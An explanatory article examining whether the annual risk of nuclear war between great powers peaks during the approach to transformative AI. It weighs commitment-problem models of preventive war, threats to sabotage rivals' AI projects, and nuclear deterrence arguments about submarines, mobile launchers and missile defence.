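# Whether nuclear war risk peaks during the approach to transformative AI

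## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) and international security think the annual chance of nuclear war between great powers will be highest in the years just before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. These analysts mainly argue that a state expecting a rival to dominate it may attack first, while an attack can still change the outcome. Other analysts disagree. Some think nuclear arsenals will keep deterring attack whatever AI does. Some think rivals can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and others expect the risk to peak later, once a state has the technology.

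Suppose the leaders of a nuclear-armed state conclude from intelligence reports that a nuclear-armed rival is about a year from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect the rival will then be able to find their missile submarines or cripple their launch systems. Their arsenal works today, but they doubt it will in eighteen months. They can wait and trust the rival's restraint. They can offer a bargain, though the rival has no obvious way to bind itself once it is much stronger. They can also attack the rival's data centres, with malware or missiles, and risk retaliation. *Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a fictional version of this scenario in which the United States is the fearful state. Congress comes to support an ultimatum threatening a nuclear strike unless China quickly stops developing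 AI.

This could happen even if the rival is nowhere near superintelligence, as long as the frightened leaders believe it is close. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND, a US policy research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the fear that a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming first strike could motivate an attack, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

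### Yearly risk, peak and concentration

Yearly risk is the chance that nuclear war starts in a given year, if it has not started before. The approach is the period in which governments believe transformative AI is near but no state yet has it. Risk peaks during the approach if yearly risk is higher in that period than both before and after it. Someone can accept that an AI race raises the risk of nuclear war and still reject the claim that it peaks during the approach, because they expect the risk to keep rising after transformative AI arrives.

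Concentration is the share of a longer period's total risk that falls within the approach, and it can be small even when the peak is steep. If, for illustration, yearly risk over the 75 years to 2100 is 0.5% in ordinary years and 2% in each of five approach years, the chance that nuclear war starts in that period is about 36%. Only about a quarter of that chance falls within the approach, even though each approach year is four times as dangerous as an ordinary one, because there are seventy ordinary years and only five approach years. Concentration can also be high without any peak. If yearly risk stays at 0.5% and governments spend fifty of the 75 years believing that transformative AI is near, roughly two thirds of the total risk falls within the approach.

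Writers on this subject often fail to separate the idea that yearly risk peaks from the idea that risk accumulates over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, remark in passing that nuclear deterrence is statistically near-certain to fail in the long run. Their point is about accumulation, since any yearly risk that stays above some fixed level greater than zero makes failure nearly certain over enough years. This holds whether or not yearly risk peaks during the approach to transformative AI.

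### What is arriving, and how large an advantage it would give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Burdette and Demelash use the term in roughly this way in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether developing AGI could tempt states into war. Rendall and colleagues set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. In the RAND volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps requires autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several domains, and assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoids relying on the term in the same volume because people mean so many things by it, but he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than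 people. A government that shared Brundage's forecast in 2025 was already in the approach to transformative AI, while one that shared Kreps's assumption might not enter it for another decade or more.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level (AGI) to far beyond it (superintelligence). According to Rendall and colleagues, superintelligence might develop slowly, giving states and societies time to adapt, or AI systems might help build successively better AI systems, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. In a slow takeoff, a rival has years to watch, copy, negotiate or attack, but in a fast one, the last useful moment to act may come before anyone has firm proof of a threat.

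The prize that would justify so much alarm is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military advantage to effectively take over the world, and advises against pursuing it. Being ahead falls far short of this, since a state might have the best AI, the richest economy and the strongest conventional forces and still be unable to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks even a state with AGI would be in this position.

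### Mutual assured destruction and the two kinds of first attack

Fearon's confidence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that keeps submarines at sea or mobile launchers on land can lose most of its weapons and still destroy its attacker's cities. When both rivals have this ability, neither gains by starting a nuclear war, and neither has to hurry in a crisis, because it could still retaliate if attacked first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD gives less protection against accidents and false alarms, because leaders have so little time to decide.

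*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a short formula. Let V be the gain from a successful first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, D the damage suffered if it fails, and I the upfront cost of acting. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the gain has to exceed

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

The worse a nuclear war would be, the larger the gain needed to tempt anyone into one. If I is zero, an attack with an even chance of success needs a gain as large as the damage, while an attack with a 95% chance needs a gain only one nineteenth as large. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two defenders of nuclear deterrence, reject the idea that leaders would attack at 95%. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* summarises their view that the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast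 damage, and that most leaders would want complete certainty before they struck.

The formula also assigns no loss to waiting, since under MAD the state that waits survives. The claim about the approach to transformative AI drops this assumption. A government that believes waiting means domination by a rival will count a large loss from waiting too, and a strike with a poor expected result may then look like the better of two bad choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further by assuming, in its model of the AGI race, that the state which gets AGI first dominates the other completely, leaving no credible second strike. Fearon disputes this premise. Much of the disagreement over a peak is about how many governments would come to believe it.

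A state that fears a rival may start a preventive war to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, or make a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. Bertrand Russell considered the first kind after the Second World War. As Perkins (1994) reconstructs his position, Russell hoped that the United States, while it alone had the atomic bomb, could threaten the Soviet Union with war and so get it to agree to world government or to international control of atomic energy. The threat relied on the American monopoly, which would not last, and Russell was not responding to an imminent Soviet attack, so the war he was prepared to threaten was preventive.

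Writers on AI often say "preemptive" where this definition calls for "preventive". The nuclear strike in *Please don't win the AI race* is a response to a Chinese lead in AI, not to an imminent Chinese attack. The distinction matters for judging when the danger arises, because a preventive motive can last as long as a rival's project does, which may be years, whereas a preemptive motive lasts only for the days or hours of a crisis. The two motives can also reinforce each other, since a state that expects a preventive raid on its data centres has some reason to strike the raider first.

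### Four periods and four views

The dispute is easier to follow if we split time into four periods: the years before governments take AI seriously as a source of military power, the approach to transformative AI, its arrival in at least one state, and the years after. For each period, the table gives only the direction of change in yearly risk that each view implies.

| View | Before | The approach | Arrival | After |
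|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger peaks in the approach | Ordinary level | Highest, because fear of later domination is a reason to attack now | Falls once a lead is secure or a settlement exists | Lower than in the approach |
| Nuclear deterrence rules out a peak | Ordinary level | Little changed | Little changed, unless takeoff is too fast for states to adapt | Little changed for great-power war; other dangers grow |
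| Threats of sabotage keep the race stable | Ordinary level | Tension rises, but the prospect of sabotage discourages a dash for dominance | Delayed, or on terms that rivals accept | Depends on those terms |
| Greater danger comes during or after arrival | Ordinary level | Rising | High, because the leader may attack before rivals catch up | High or unsettled while new weapons spread |

All four views share a starting premise but differ on what alarmed governments will do. Supporters of the approach view have to explain why risk would fall as well as why it would rise, and they have several possible explanations for the fall. The front-runner's lead might become so secure that nobody can usefully resist it. Rivals might reach a settlement, or AI itself might make settlements easier to keep.

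Kreps dates the danger to the same years for a different reason, one that does not require any government to choose preventive war. In what she calls the pre-AGI zone, states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend, and she expects this uncertainty to cause miscalculation more than anyone's capabilities do. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union accompanied crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that the risk would fall after AGI arrives because AGI could model how a crisis would unfold and so reduce misreading on all sides.

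The deterrence view has an exception. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt, though they think even a fast takeoff faces constraints that its forecasters underrate. Fearon sees the larger threat in AGI that helps small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and undermine societies from within. That is a serious danger after AGI arrives, but it is different from nuclear war between great powers.

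The sabotage view accepts that the approach will be tense. Its supporters expect an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that this will become the default as governments recognize the possibility. The view that places the danger at arrival gives the leading country, rather than its rivals, the motive for war. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the country with AGI may attack its rivals to conquer them before they get AGI themselves.

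### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's 2014 book contains an early version of the claim. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the observation that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and for the idea that a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of a later chapter on competition between AI projects, Bostrom thought that a close race would lead all sides to sacrifice safety and that collaboration would reduce the damage from conflict, among other benefits. In a comment included in the summary, Brundage, who wrote a chapter for RAND a decade later, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve, which he considered plausible but not obvious. Takeoff speed has remained a point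 of dispute.

Over the next decade, other writers described the motive in stronger terms. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that a race to superintelligence radically increases the probability of large-scale war. He listed the racers destroying each other's capacity to race as one way the race could end. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He meant this as a reason for the United States and its allies to win the race, but it would also give a government that was losing and believed him a reason to stop them.

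Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) made nuclear war the main subject. He took his framework from Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states fight, especially the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails. Although Fearon's theory underlies the case for a peak, he is now among the best-known sceptics about AGI overturning nuclear deterrence. He still accepts the theory but doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states far enough for it to apply.

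Cotton-Barratt wrote that the risk of nuclear war will increase as the world approaches and passes through a takeoff, which he defined as the automation of scientific and technological research. This is weaker than the claim that risk peaks before arrival, because he did not say which period would be more dangerous. But he gave one reason the danger might come earlier. If a coming technology would make a disarming first strike possible, giving its owner a clear incentive to attack, other states may have an incentive to start the war before the technology exists. He also gave an argument that does not depend on a theory of war. Suppose rapid change is as likely to cut yearly risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If yearly risk starts at 0.5%, the cut lowers it by 0.45 percentage points and the rise adds 4.5, so the average increases about fivefold. This argument depends heavily on the two changes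 being equally likely. It also applies to any period of upheaval, so it cannot by itself show that risk peaks during the approach.

The debate reached a wider policy audience in 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will prevent it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and power supplies. Critics replied that this doctrine of threatened attack, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could itself cause war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,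 a reply published in AI Frontiers, argues that the incentive for conflict comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Both sides expect the approach to superintelligence to be tense, but they disagree about the remedy.

The RAND volume followed in September 2025. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as survivable missiles made the Cold War more stable. By then the question had shifted from Bostrom's, which was what states would do if a rival really were about to gain decisive power, to what they would do if they merely thought so.

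### Why the date of the danger matters

Agreements, inspection methods and communication channels between rivals take time to build, and they are most useful if they are in place when yearly risk is highest. If risk peaks during the approach to transformative AI, governments have to start before most of them feel any urgency. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before strong and trusted AI tools exist for inspecting arms or negotiating settlements, and suggests that speeding up those tools could shorten the period of risk. If the worst years come after transformative AI arrives, the terms on which the leading state shares its power matter more, and there may be somewhat longer to work them out.

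The total risk of nuclear war during the approach to transformative AI depends on how long the approach lasts as well as on the yearly risk. Kreps favours shortening it by moving quickly towards AGI, with enough openness for rivals to follow one another's progress, so that states spend less time guessing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in effect reply that a race takes away the time states need to calm crises and reach agreements. Both could be right, since if a faster race halved the length of the approach and doubled the yearly risk, the total risk would hardly change.

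How to divide effort over a longer period depends on how concentrated the risk is in the approach years. With the earlier illustrative figures, halving yearly risk during the five approach years prevents about one percentage point of risk a year, or five points in all. Halving it in the seventy ordinary years prevents only a quarter of a point a year, but about seventeen points in total. Someone with a single year of effort to spend should aim at the peak, but a lasting improvement in warning systems or crisis communication might do more good outside it.

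## The case that nuclear danger is greatest just before transformative AI arrives

The argument for a peak has four premises about the leaders of a state that is falling behind. They believe a rival will soon have AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. They cannot trust the rival's promises not to use that advantage against them. They think force can stop the rival now but will be useless once the technology exists. They expect to lose more by waiting than by going to war. Leaders who hold all four beliefs have only a short time to attack.

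The danger rises to a peak because leaders have limited time to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Long before transformative AI, few leaders think any rival is close to such an advantage, so most see no reason to fight over one. Once a rival has the advantage, fighting can no longer take it away. Leaders have both a reason to attack and some hope of succeeding only in the years between.

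### A decisive advantage and promises that cannot bind

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would justify such fear only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because other states could match gradual gains with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation, which people who trust nuclear deterrence doubt that any AI could do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a state which alone develops superintelligence is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage. Such a state might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it, though leaders would have little better to go on.

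States usually keep agreements because breaking them has bad consequences. Cotton-Barratt, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, compares international commitments to a repeated game, in which a state that cheats can expect its rivals to punish it later. Nobody can punish a state with a decisive advantage, so it would honour earlier treaties only as long as it chose to. The LessWrong writer adds that other countries would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the gains and leave them alone.

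### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight even though war is costly. Two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide what is in dispute in line with those odds. The usual account of preventive war does not solve this puzzle, because a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and so has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. Fearon asked why such an offer might fail.

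In his model, a rising state, A, demands a share of the disputed prize in each period, and its rival, B, either accepts or fights. A war settles the matter permanently, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂, which is higher, in every later period. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will tolerate, and no authority can hold it to an earlier promise to ask for less. The most A can do to keep the peace is to let B have the entire prize during the first period. B still attacks if

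δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period relative to the current one. The formula assumes that c is modest. If war would cost B more than B could hope to win, B gives in whatever A demands.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 90%, and B's losses from war equal one period's prize. If δ is 0.9, all present and future prizes together are worth ten times one period's prize. By fighting at once, B expects to win half of that, or five periods' prizes, and to lose one in the war, which leaves four. By waiting, B gets at most one period's prize and nothing afterwards, because A will then be strong enough to demand everything. B therefore fights, although both sides would prefer a binding agreement to share the prize.

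Neither side has made a mistake, since both know the odds and understand each other's motives. Fearon observes that war happens partly because they agree about how power will shift. B fights to avoid "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, even if A has no plan to attack later. A government that feared a rival's AI could therefore choose war because it expected to have to give way in every later dispute, even if it did not expect an invasion.

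The deal also fails because B cannot commit to fighting later rather than giving in. If it could, A would gain no bargaining power from its new strength, and B would have no reason to fight now. Supporters of nuclear deterrence think a secure arsenal gives a state something close to that commitment. The rising state can also remove the motive for war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. With AI, the equivalent might be sharing computing power or advanced models, but a front-runner that shared enough to reassure its rival would have little lead left.

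Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict, including preventive war. The parties cannot commit to future divisions, each can secure an expected share by fighting, fighting destroys some of the prize, and power shifts over time. They fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what they would save by keeping the peace. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for preventive war becomes

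Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. The speed of the shift matters because a slow change gives the two sides many chances to adjust their bargain. If AI transforms military power between one round of talks and the next, they have none.

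Powell's condition also poses a problem for the argument about AI. If war destroys half the prize or more, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a change in probability, so no shift in power could make war worthwhile. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. The case for a peak therefore requires a kind of attack that might stay limited, so that leaders face a risk of nuclear war rather than a certainty.

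Only one rival can have a decisive advantage, but Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not explain war by itself. The rivals could draw lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war, and both would do better on average than by fighting. The obstacle is again commitment, because the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

Better information does not always reduce the risk of war. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which moved closer to war as it became surer that it could not accept Hitler's demands. Similarly, proof from inspections that a rival was close to superintelligence could frighten a government that had previously been unsure. The LessWrong writer thinks greater openness about AI would probably make war less likely but concedes that it could backfire in this way.

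Fearon was cautious about how often a commitment problem is enough to start a war. He thought fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably caused the war only when combined with other factors, such as each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve. If the same is true of AI, an expected shift in power would make other crises more dangerous but might not start a war by itself.

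### When attacking looks better than waiting

A simple calculation shows how the four premises combine. Let q be the leaders' estimate of the chance that the rival will dominate them if they do nothing, and V the loss they would suffer from domination. Let s be the chance that an attack stops the rival, e the chance that it escalates to nuclear war, and L the loss from nuclear war. If the leaders wait, they expect to lose q × V. If they attack, the chance of domination falls to q × (1 − s), but they add an expected loss of e × L from nuclear war. Attacking is the smaller loss when

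q × s × V > e × L

The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates of any real government's beliefs. V is 1, so an L of 1.5 means the leaders consider nuclear war 1.5 times as bad as domination.

| Case | s | e | L | Belief (q) needed to justify attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on data centres | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Above 0.6 |
| The same strike, half as likely to work | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Above 1.2, so no belief is enough |
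| Malware attack, less effective but much safer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.5 | Above 0.15 |
| Strike, if nuclear war seems five times as bad as domination | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | Above 2, so no belief is enough |
| Strike, if nuclear war seems half as bad as domination | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Above 0.2 |

Leaders considering the strike on data centres would hold back if they put the chance of escalation above one in three, even if they were certain of future domination. Doubts about whether the strike would work are just as powerful, since halving s, the chance of success, doubles how certain they must be of future domination before they would strike.

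Leaders who could choose between the malware and the strike would prefer the malware if their belief were between 0.15 and 0.9, and the strike only above 0.9, when its greater chance of success is worth the extra nuclear risk. On these numbers, the most likely attack is malware, which is also the least likely to start a nuclear war, although leaders whose malware failed might try again or turn to missiles.

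The formula leaves out some drawbacks of attacking, such as conventional retaliation and the possibility that the victim speeds up its AI project in response. It also leaves out the chance that waiting leads to nuclear war anyway, which would make attacking look better. Leaders who already expect a crisis with the rival may think that starting one early adds little to the risk.

### Why the case for racing is also a case for attack

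Katzke and Futerman address their argument to Americans who want a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence before China does. They think the case for such a project assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. If China and Russia share those assumptions, they must see the American project as a threat to their survival, and they have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman do not defend the assumptions. They conclude only that someone who accepts them cannot also think that racing is safe, so their argument does not apply to anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive.

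They grant that a full American nuclear response would threaten the attacker's survival as much as losing the race would. But an attacker might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear one. The attack could use malware, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use. Katzke and Futerman argue that having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since leaders would expect milder retaliation. More frequent attacks would not necessarily increase the overall risk of nuclear war. If malware is one-tenth as likely as missiles to cause escalation, as in the table, then replacing missiles with malware raises the nuclear risk only if attacks become more than ten times as frequent.

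Secrecy and security do not solve the problem. If spies can steal the front-runner's research, its rivals keep pace. If security keeps the spies out, force is the rivals' remaining way to avoid defeat. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in a few guarded places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, in which a state could race without a significant risk of war:

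- **Rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean.** Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have nobody to race against. However, American companies may build superintelligence for commercial reasons, with or without a race between governments, so an unaware rival is possible.
- **The front-runner hides its progress.** They consider this unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But these signs reveal a project's size better than they reveal how close it is to superintelligence. As the LessWrong writer notes, satellites can show a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.
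- **Rivals think they can win.** A state that expects to come first has less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that such a close race would leave the front-runner no spare time to make its systems safe.

Katzke and Futerman propose mutual restraint. They think racing is so dangerous that each side would hold back if it could verify that the other was doing the same. This is more optimistic than Fearon's model, in which the stronger state always gains by breaking its word. Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner of a race to suffer, because it might lose control of its AI or see its political system collapse. Leaders who dismissed those dangers would still face Fearon's problem.

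### Misjudgement, hidden information and leaders' own interests

Fearon's model shows that war can happen even when leaders make no mistakes, but real leaders make many. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes fundamentally unstable situations, where no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest, from situations where one exists but leaders fail to find it. They might fail because each side insists on terms it wrongly believes are fair, or because the only workable arrangement is complicated and unfamiliar and nobody has time to build trust in it.

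He expects rapid technological change to give states more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state with a military advantage may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without helping its rivals copy or counter it. Those rivals then underestimate the state's strength and refuse to make concessions. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals may draw different conclusions about who is ahead. A state might also not know that an enemy's secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Two states might then go to war, each expecting to win.

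Cotton-Barratt also worries that leaders' interests will diverge from those of their citizens. Nuclear war would be deeply unpopular, which restrains leaders who need other people's support. A dictator who hoped to rule with AI alone might feel less restrained, and even elected leaders might come to doubt that the next election would decide their future. In the table, a leader who thinks nuclear war is half as bad as domination by a rival would order the strike once q passed 0.2, rather than 0.6. National pride could have a similar effect, because it rules out settlements that most people could accept. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends that states agree to share the power that AI brings as well as its material benefits.

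These dangers strengthen the case that an AI race increases the risk of nuclear war, but they are weaker evidence that the risk peaks before transformative AI arrives, because confusion, secrecy and self-interested leaders would remain afterwards. Of the causes Cotton-Barratt discusses, the chance to attack before a rival becomes unstoppable most clearly ends at arrival. He calls the risk of war very concerning but is not confident in any estimate of its size. He is also unsure whether it is greater than the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) or from permanent totalitarian rule.

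### Can leaders be convinced while force still works?

The weakest part of the argument is that leaders must be fairly sure a rival is about to dominate them, yet still believe an attack would stop it. In the formula, q and s must be high at the same time. Leaders are likely to become more certain as the rival's AI improves, but an attack may become less likely to work, because the rival has had time to protect its data centres, copy its models to other sites and train more people who know how to rebuild them.

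Suppose q rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the approach while s falls steadily from 1 to 0. The product q × s is then greatest at the halfway point, where it is 0.25. If V is 1, L is 1.5 and e is 0.2, leaders attack only when q × s is above 0.3, so they never attack. If s instead stays at 0.6 until just before arrival, they attack as soon as q passes 0.5. The case for a peak therefore depends heavily on how long force remains useful after leaders become convinced.

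Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, concede most of this difficulty. They note that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still only a theoretical possibility. They doubt that a state could reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also find it hard to imagine either of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, starting a war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", because both have nuclear weapons. But they argue that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

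The Cuban comparison supports only part of their reply. It shows that leaders will accept some nuclear risk to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. But American leaders had photographs of the missiles and a good idea of what the weapons could do, while leaders who feared a rival's AI would probably have neither comparable evidence nor experience of the threat. Bostrom thought a visible intelligence explosion was most likely to provoke such a gamble. It could provide that evidence while the rival's data centres were still vulnerable, but it might be over before leaders understood what they were seeing.

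Katzke and Futerman identify a related problem. If one country pulls ahead gradually, its rivals have time to intervene, but its advances also spread across borders, so the rivals can probably stay competitive without fighting. A sudden leap is more likely to be decisive but gives rivals less warning. A preventive attack therefore requires progress fast enough to threaten domination but slow enough for rivals to notice and act.

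The argument also combines features of two kinds of war. In the models of Fearon and Powell, war can be worth the damage because the winner takes the prize and the dispute ends. A limited strike on data centres is less dangerous because it might not lead to nuclear war, but it also settles much less. The victim would still have its scientists and its knowledge, and it would have a new reason to hurry. The attacker might have to strike again a year or two later, risking escalation each time.

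Delaying the front-runner is most useful to a state close behind, which can overtake it while it rebuilds. But that state may prefer to keep racing, as Katzke and Futerman's third exception suggests. A state far behind has more to fear, but a year's delay would not let it catch up. A state might have the strongest motive for a limited attack if it was close enough to benefit from a delay but had recently lost hope of winning without one, for example because its rival had made a breakthrough or cut off its supply of chips.

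An AI race could lead to war over Taiwan even if leaders were unsure whether superintelligence was possible. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Fearon's work helps to explain why. When territory is itself a source of military power, giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation, so the state may fight rather than make a concession it would otherwise accept. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to see Taiwan's chip factories as a source of military power, they would find it harder to compromise over the island.

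## The case that nuclear deterrence rules out such a peak

The case for a peak assumes that transformative AI would let one state dominate nuclear-armed rivals, which James Fearon rejects in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is, and can resist coercion over its vital interests. If so, reaching AGI first would bring no sudden military leap, and rivals would have little reason to risk war to prevent it. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on how advanced AI becomes.

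### What a nuclear arsenal protects

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has been unable to make it give them up. A country that used AI to multiply its economic output would face the same limit against a nuclear-armed state.

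Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Fearon thinks nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about what is at stake, as they did over Berlin and Cuba.

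An arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars more easily, so if the United States lost the AGI race, it would lose much of its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious defeat, but much less serious than the domination a government might start a preventive war to avoid.

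AI could remove this protection in three ways. It could help an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also stop any missiles that survived, or block the order to launch them.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. In his and Lalwani's interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

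A country whose submarines are being tracked can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack. The US Navy has had a temporary advantage before. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

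Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, look more vulnerable. Russia and China rely on them heavily, and finding them is the kind of pattern recognition that AI does well. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs from military parades could help train the software. Better tracking would shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard. But *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) lists cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys, sending fewer radio signals and driving the trucks faster. A state could adopt all of these without advanced AI of its own.

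Fearon adds more drastic options. A state that feared for its submarines could move some of them to a large inland lake, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't reach them, although satellites would then have a much smaller area to search. It could also hide weapons in advance on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the rival's territory. These options would help preserve the ability to retaliate, but several would make the world more dangerous.

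### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and make interceptors lighter and cheaper. An enemy could respond by adding decoys, which cost less than interceptors, and by staging misleading missile tests, which the software would have to learn from.

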